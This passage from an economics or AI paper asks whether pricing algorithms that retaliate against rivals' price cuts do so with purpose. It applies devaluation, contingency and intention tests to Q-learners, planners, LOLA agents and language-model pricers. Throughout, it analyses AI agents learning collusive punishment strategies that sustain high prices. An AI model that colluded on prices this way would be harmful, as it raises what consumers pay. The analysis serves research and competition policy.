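According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues reject the language of threats in the 2026 journal version of their article. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso share their view that algorithms are "neither tempted nor deterred" and that the useful question is whether a strategy is a best response. In the 2022 version, den Boer and colleagues had already called a strategy a human interpretation of the dynamics that an algorithm generates. They also argued that "autonomous" describes how people perceive an algorithm, since the algorithm only does what its programmer wrote.

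A thought experiment makes the case stronger. Suppose a researcher saves A's table after every round of a training run. The researcher then trains B again from the same starting point, with the same random draws, against this recording. A's table changes over time exactly as before, but B's replies no longer have any influence on the changes. B's update uses only the two prices and B's own profit, so every round repeats itself and B ends with exactly the same table. It will retaliate just as hard, having trained against a rival that it could not teach anything. (With new random draws, live and recorded training would diverge, because a live A would react to B's new prices. B's formula would still give no weight to that reaction.)

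The same argument applies without a rival. If changes in the weather moved demand in the pattern that A's prices now do, B would learn the same table entries. The terms "rival", "undercut" and "threat" come from the researcher's description, since nothing in the table distinguishes a rival's price cut from a cold spell.

Den Boer and colleagues conclude that all algorithmic collusion is pre-programmed, which goes further than this argument allows. They reason that anyone who studied the equations could have known that collusive equilibria existed. But in their own simulations, the same program led some pairs to win-stay, lose-shift and others to always-low. The programmer's formula made both outcomes possible, but which one a given pair reached depended on its training history. A can also be "deterred" without having a mind, in the sense that its entry for undercutting is lower than it would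 be if B did not retaliate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use the word this way when they write of "deterrence-in-effect".

Calling a strategy a best response does not settle whether an agent chose it for a reason. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A table of random numbers could likewise be a best response to its partner by luck. The paper distinguishes a reason from an accident by whether the behaviour would change if its consequences did. This can be tested, and both sides of the dispute could accept the result.

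### When later profit stops counting

Psychologists have tests for whether an animal chooses an action for its effect. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or only because the lever now triggers pressing. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine call an action goal-directed if it depends on knowing what the action produces and on currently wanting that outcome.

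Outcome devaluation tests the second condition. After training, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the lever. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn from new presses that they lead to food it now dislikes. If it presses less, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with the food's new value. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

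The equivalent test for a pricing agent is to make later profit worthless and record the agent's next price before any new profits arrive. A Q-learner fails this test even if it is still learning. Each entry in its table is a single sum of present and later profit, calculated with the old discount factor, and it changes only when the agent visits it again. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan compared stored values like these to habits, and planning with a model of the environment to goal-directed action.

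A planner here is a program that uses the pricing rule of its rival, A, to calculate the profit from each possible course of action. Suppose A plays win-stay, lose-shift and both firms have been charging 1.925. Keeping the price is worth 6.750 and undercutting once is worth 6.672, so the planner keeps it. If later profit stops counting, keeping the price is worth 0.3375 and undercutting is worth 0.3679, so the planner undercuts immediately. A Q-table that still holds the original values keeps charging 1.925.

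This tests the agent's restraint, but testing its retaliation is harder. If A has undercut and is about to charge 1.473 again, B earns 0.2229 by matching that price and 0.1180 by staying high, so a planner that ignored future profit would also match. With only two prices, the low one always earns more in the current round. Retaliating therefore never sacrifices current profit, and devaluation can't show whether anything else influences the agent's choice.

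A third, much lower price changes this. Suppose that after any departure from 1.925, both firms must charge 1.20 for one round before they return, and that they must repeat the punishment round if either charges something else. This is a simple version of Abreu's stick and carrot. Under the demand formula, each firm earns 0.098 when both charge 1.20, but a firm that charged 1.37 while its rival charged 1.20 would earn 0.121.

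| Price in the punishment round | Value when later profit counts | Value when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 (carry out the punishment) | 6.511 | 0.098 |
| 1.37 (best price for the round) | 6.306 | 0.121 |

Here a planner punishes only because of what happens afterwards, and devaluation would reveal this immediately. Agents in the 2020 market have less room to sacrifice profit in this way. The lowest price there is about 1.43, and when both agents charge it, each loses less than 0.001 in profit compared with its best reply. An agent could still sacrifice more by charging a very low price after its rival had already raised its own again.

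Tran and Yu's experiment with GPT-5.2 comes closest to a real devaluation test. When instructed that future profit did not count, the model followed a forced cut less closely before it had any new profits to learn from, which a Q-table could not have done. But the instruction may have changed GPT-5.2's restraint rather than its retaliation, as with the planner in the two-price market. Repeating the test where retaliation reduces current profit, as it does at 1.20, would show whether the model retaliates for the sake of later profit too.

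### When high prices come back anyway

Contingency degradation, the other test from animal learning, leaves the food as attractive as before but delivers it just as often when the rat does not press the lever. A rat that presses in order to get food then has no reason to continue. In the pricing version of the test, A would return to its high price on schedule whatever B did in the meantime. B should then stop retaliating if it does so to bring A back to the high price.

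*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward and colleagues, uses a similar idea to define intention formally. It builds on a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent intends to influence something if, roughly, influencing it is a reason for the agent's choice of policy. The paper narrows this to particular outcomes. In simplified form, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if some other policy would have served it at least as well had that outcome been guaranteed.

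The definition is meant for agents that choose by expected payoff, so we can apply it to a planner or to a Q-learner whose Q-table entries are accurate. The first two rows below use the two-price market with win-stay, lose-shift players, and the third uses the punishment at 1.20.

| B's choice | Alternative | Outcome guaranteed | Value of B's choice | Value of the alternative, with the guarantee |
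|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep charging 1.925 | Undercut to 1.473 | A charges 1.925 next round | 6.750 | 6.780 |
| Match A's cut at 1.473 | Stay at 1.925 | A charges 1.925 from the following round | 6.635 | 6.530 |
| Punish at 1.20 | Charge 1.37 | Both charge 1.925 next round | 6.511 | 6.534 |

In the first row, B would undercut A if A's price were guaranteed to stay high, so B keeps its own price high in order to keep A's high. In the second row, B would match A's price cut even if A were guaranteed to return to the high price, so bringing A back is not B's reason for matching. In the third row, B does punish A in order to bring it back to the high price.

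The two ways of thinking about purpose give different answers for the middle row. Earlier recovery adds 0.109 to the value of matching, so it helped to raise the entry, and on Wright's account it can be part of what the retaliation is for. But the other 0.105 is enough for matching to be chosen without it. A manager who would match a competitor's price for today's sales alone may welcome the end of the price war, but ending it isn't her reason for matching. The intention test seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether retaliation is deliberate, and the best-understood retaliating strategy in this literature fails it.

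Ward and colleagues also object that one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions lets an agent intend outcomes it cannot influence. This matters if B's rival plays grim trigger, because after an undercut the rival charges the low price for ever. B's retaliation then can't be an attempt to bring the rival's price back up, however profitable it is.

One language-model experiment happens to have the structure of contingency degradation. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a scripted rival that returned to the monopoly price whatever the model did, and the model still learned to match the rival's last price. Matching is immediately profitable against a rival that has already raised its price again, so deterrence played no part in how the model learned it. But in the pairs where matching later made a cut unprofitable, the forced-deviation test alone would have given good reason to suspect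 punishment.

### When the rival's rule changes

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse that can step left or right to find cheese but sometimes slips. If the floor changes so that the mouse usually slides in the direction opposite to its step, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start stepping the other way.

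The definition depends on when the change happens. An agent can adapt to an intervention made before it settles on a policy, but not to one made afterwards, in a single episode. A forced price cut comes after B has settled on its policy. Changing A's rule and letting B train again allows B to adapt, and it provides much more evidence about why B retaliates.

Suppose B has learned win-stay, lose-shift against a rival with the same strategy. Now replace the rival with one that plays tit-for-tat, copying B's last price. If an experimenter forces this rival to undercut once, it goes straight back to the high price by itself, because B's last price was high. B should therefore hold its price, which is worth 6.750, whereas charging the low price once and then returning is worth 6.572. With its table frozen, B does this instead:

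| Round | A (tit-for-tat) | B (frozen win-stay, lose-shift) | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cut | low | high | 0.1180 |
| 1 | high | low | 0.3679 |
| 2 | low | low | 0.2229 |
| 3 | low | high | 0.1180 |
| 4 | high | low | 0.3679 |

The last three rounds repeat forever, and B averages 0.236 per round when it could be earning 0.3375. Its retaliation previously restored high prices but now prevents them from returning, and the frozen agent keeps retaliating anyway.

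If B's learning is on, the loop eventually ends, even without random exploration. The table entries along the loop fall as B earns low profits. Any strategy that keeps answering A's undercut with a low price is worth at most 4.92 against this rival, while B's entry for holding its price is still 6.42, so holding eventually has the highest entry. B then holds its price while A is also charging the high price, and both stay there.

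Kenton and colleagues add a second step, which checks whether something matters to an agent for its own sake or only as a means. The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese, so it would stop adapting to changes in how it slips if its position had no effect on whether it got cheese. The equivalent for B is training with a discount factor of zero, so that A's later prices have no effect on the payoff B is learning to maximise. B then learns to respond to an undercut with the low price against either rival, because that earns more in the round, and it no longer adapts to A's rule. So in normal training, A's later prices matter to B as a means to profit, which makes B's behaviour instrumental.

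Only the training process passes this test. Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy by itself generally does not count as an agent, because after training it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. They compare it to a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, although designers who knew about the heater would have built the thermostat differently. Freezing B keeps its table intact but removes the process that would have revised the entries, which was the only part of the system sensitive to consequences.

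Much of the dispute over purpose arises because people are looking at different systems. Those who call the retaliation instrumental are describing how training shaped it, while those who find no threat are looking at the table that training produced. The results from the 15-price market fit this division. Courthoud's agents found better strategies when they retrained against a frozen rival, but the frozen agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched with scripted rivals kept earning little.

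Another example from Kenton and colleagues shows why looking for the purpose in a single component can mislead. In an actor-critic system, the general design of Frick's agents, the actor chooses actions based only on the critic's evaluations, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. A diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent would imply that the system isn't trying to influence anything in its environment. Kenton and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, because the actor and critic together adapt to the effects of their actions. The lack of a goal concerning the rival in B's update formula therefore doesn't prove that the learning system as a whole has no such goal.

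A language model can change its behavior even when its weights are frozen. In Tran and Yu's test, GPT-5.2 set different prices in the two versions because its prompt gave it a new goal, though its weights stayed the same. A language model might also adapt without further training if it read that its rival now copies every price. None of the language-model experiments described above tested this.

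### Agents built to change what a rival learns

Getting A to return to high prices is different from teaching A not to undercut again. The recorded-rival example shows that ordinary Q-learning gives no weight to teaching A. Some other algorithms do give weight to teaching a rival, and their behavior shows what retaliation looks like when that is one of its causes.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known one in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), usually called LOLA. An ordinary gradient learner, which improves its policy in small steps, asks which change would raise its payoff against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent also works out how the opponent is about to update its policy, and how its own policy affects that update. If a and b stand for the two firms' policies and V for their expected payoffs, B changes its policy in proportion to

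∂V_B/∂b + η · (∂V_B/∂a) · (∂²V_A/∂a∂b)

The first term is ordinary learning. In the second term, η is the size of A's learning steps, the middle factor is how much B gains when A's policy changes, and the last factor is how much B's policy changes the direction in which A learns.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. A undercuts B with probability a. Undercutting brings A 10 and costs B 20. If A undercuts, B retaliates with probability b, which costs A 15 and B 2. Compared with steady high prices, A's expected payoff is a(10 − 15b) and B's is −a(20 + 2b). Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and η is 0.01.

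The ordinary term for B is −2a, or −1. Retaliation only loses B money, so an ordinary learner retaliates less and less. The second term is 0.01 × (−21) × (−15), or 3.15. A LOLA agent adds the two terms, gets 2.15, and retaliates more. Once b passes two-thirds, undercutting loses money for A, so A learns to undercut less. B accepts the immediate loss from retaliating because of how retaliation will affect A's learning.

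If A stops learning, η is zero and the second term vanishes. B then begins to give up retaliating, even though A's pricing rule has not changed. The clearest test for the teaching motive is therefore to leave the rival's current rule unchanged, tell the agent that the rival can no longer learn, and see whether the agent still retaliates. A planner that knows only the rival's current rule would behave as before.

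Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma through strategies resembling tit-for-tat, while ordinary gradient learners mostly defected. A LOLA agent needs more information than a Q-learner has, because it must know or estimate its rival's policy and payoffs to predict the rival's next update.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that avoids calculating the opponent's update. It assumes only that the opponent tends to choose actions with high expected reward for itself. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The method multiplies the agent's accumulated past advantage by the opponent's present advantage and adds the result to the ordinary learning signal.

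Suppose A's undercut left B 20 worse off than usual, and a price war would now leave A 15 worse off. The product of −20 and −15 is +300, so training makes the price war more likely. If the previous rounds had left B 20 better off, the product would be −300, and training would make the price war less likely. The agent learns to hurt an opponent that has just hurt it and to benefit one that has just benefited it, because an opponent that acts in its own interest will then act differently. Duque and colleagues argue that earlier methods for shaping opponents, including LOLA, do this implicitly.

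Both groups tested their methods on matrix games and small simulated worlds, not on pricing markets. But den Boer and colleagues describe something related when they say that a practical colluding algorithm would need a competitive part, a collusive part and a way of switching between them. It would also have to learn how its competitor responds and allow for the competitor reading its prices as signals. They cite two algorithms that den Boer developed with co-authors as evidence that such software can be built. In a program like that, "it cut its price to discourage the other firm" could literally describe the code, because a designer wrote the reason into it. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they warn competition agencies only about pricing software that carries out a cartel agreement or that someone coded "with collusive intent".

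LOLA falls between that software and a Q-learner. Its designers programmed it to account for the opponent's learning, but not to retaliate. It learns to retaliate because retaliation changes what the opponent learns, and people usually have this purpose in mind when they call a price war a punishment.

### The agents compared

In the table below, an agent passes if its behaviour changes as we would expect if it were acting to produce the effect in question. Results marked "calculated" follow from an algorithm's formula or from the worked examples above, and the others come from experiments. The planner knows its rival's current rule but has no model of how the rival learns.

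| Agent | Later profit stops counting | High prices return anyway | Rival's rule changes | Rival stops learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, still learning | Failed: needs new rounds before it can adjust (calculated) | Passed after retraining, but only where retaliation costs current profit (calculated) | Passed after retraining | Failed (calculated) |
| Frozen Q-table | Failed (calculated) | Failed (calculated) | Failed | Failed (calculated) |
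| Planner | Passed, but for retaliation only where it costs current profit (calculated) | Passed, but only where retaliation costs current profit (calculated) | Passed (calculated) | Failed (calculated) |
| GPT-5.2 | Passed in one selected run, though perhaps only for restraint | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on prices | Not run | Failed: learned to match anyway | Not run | Not run |
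| LOLA | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed (calculated) |
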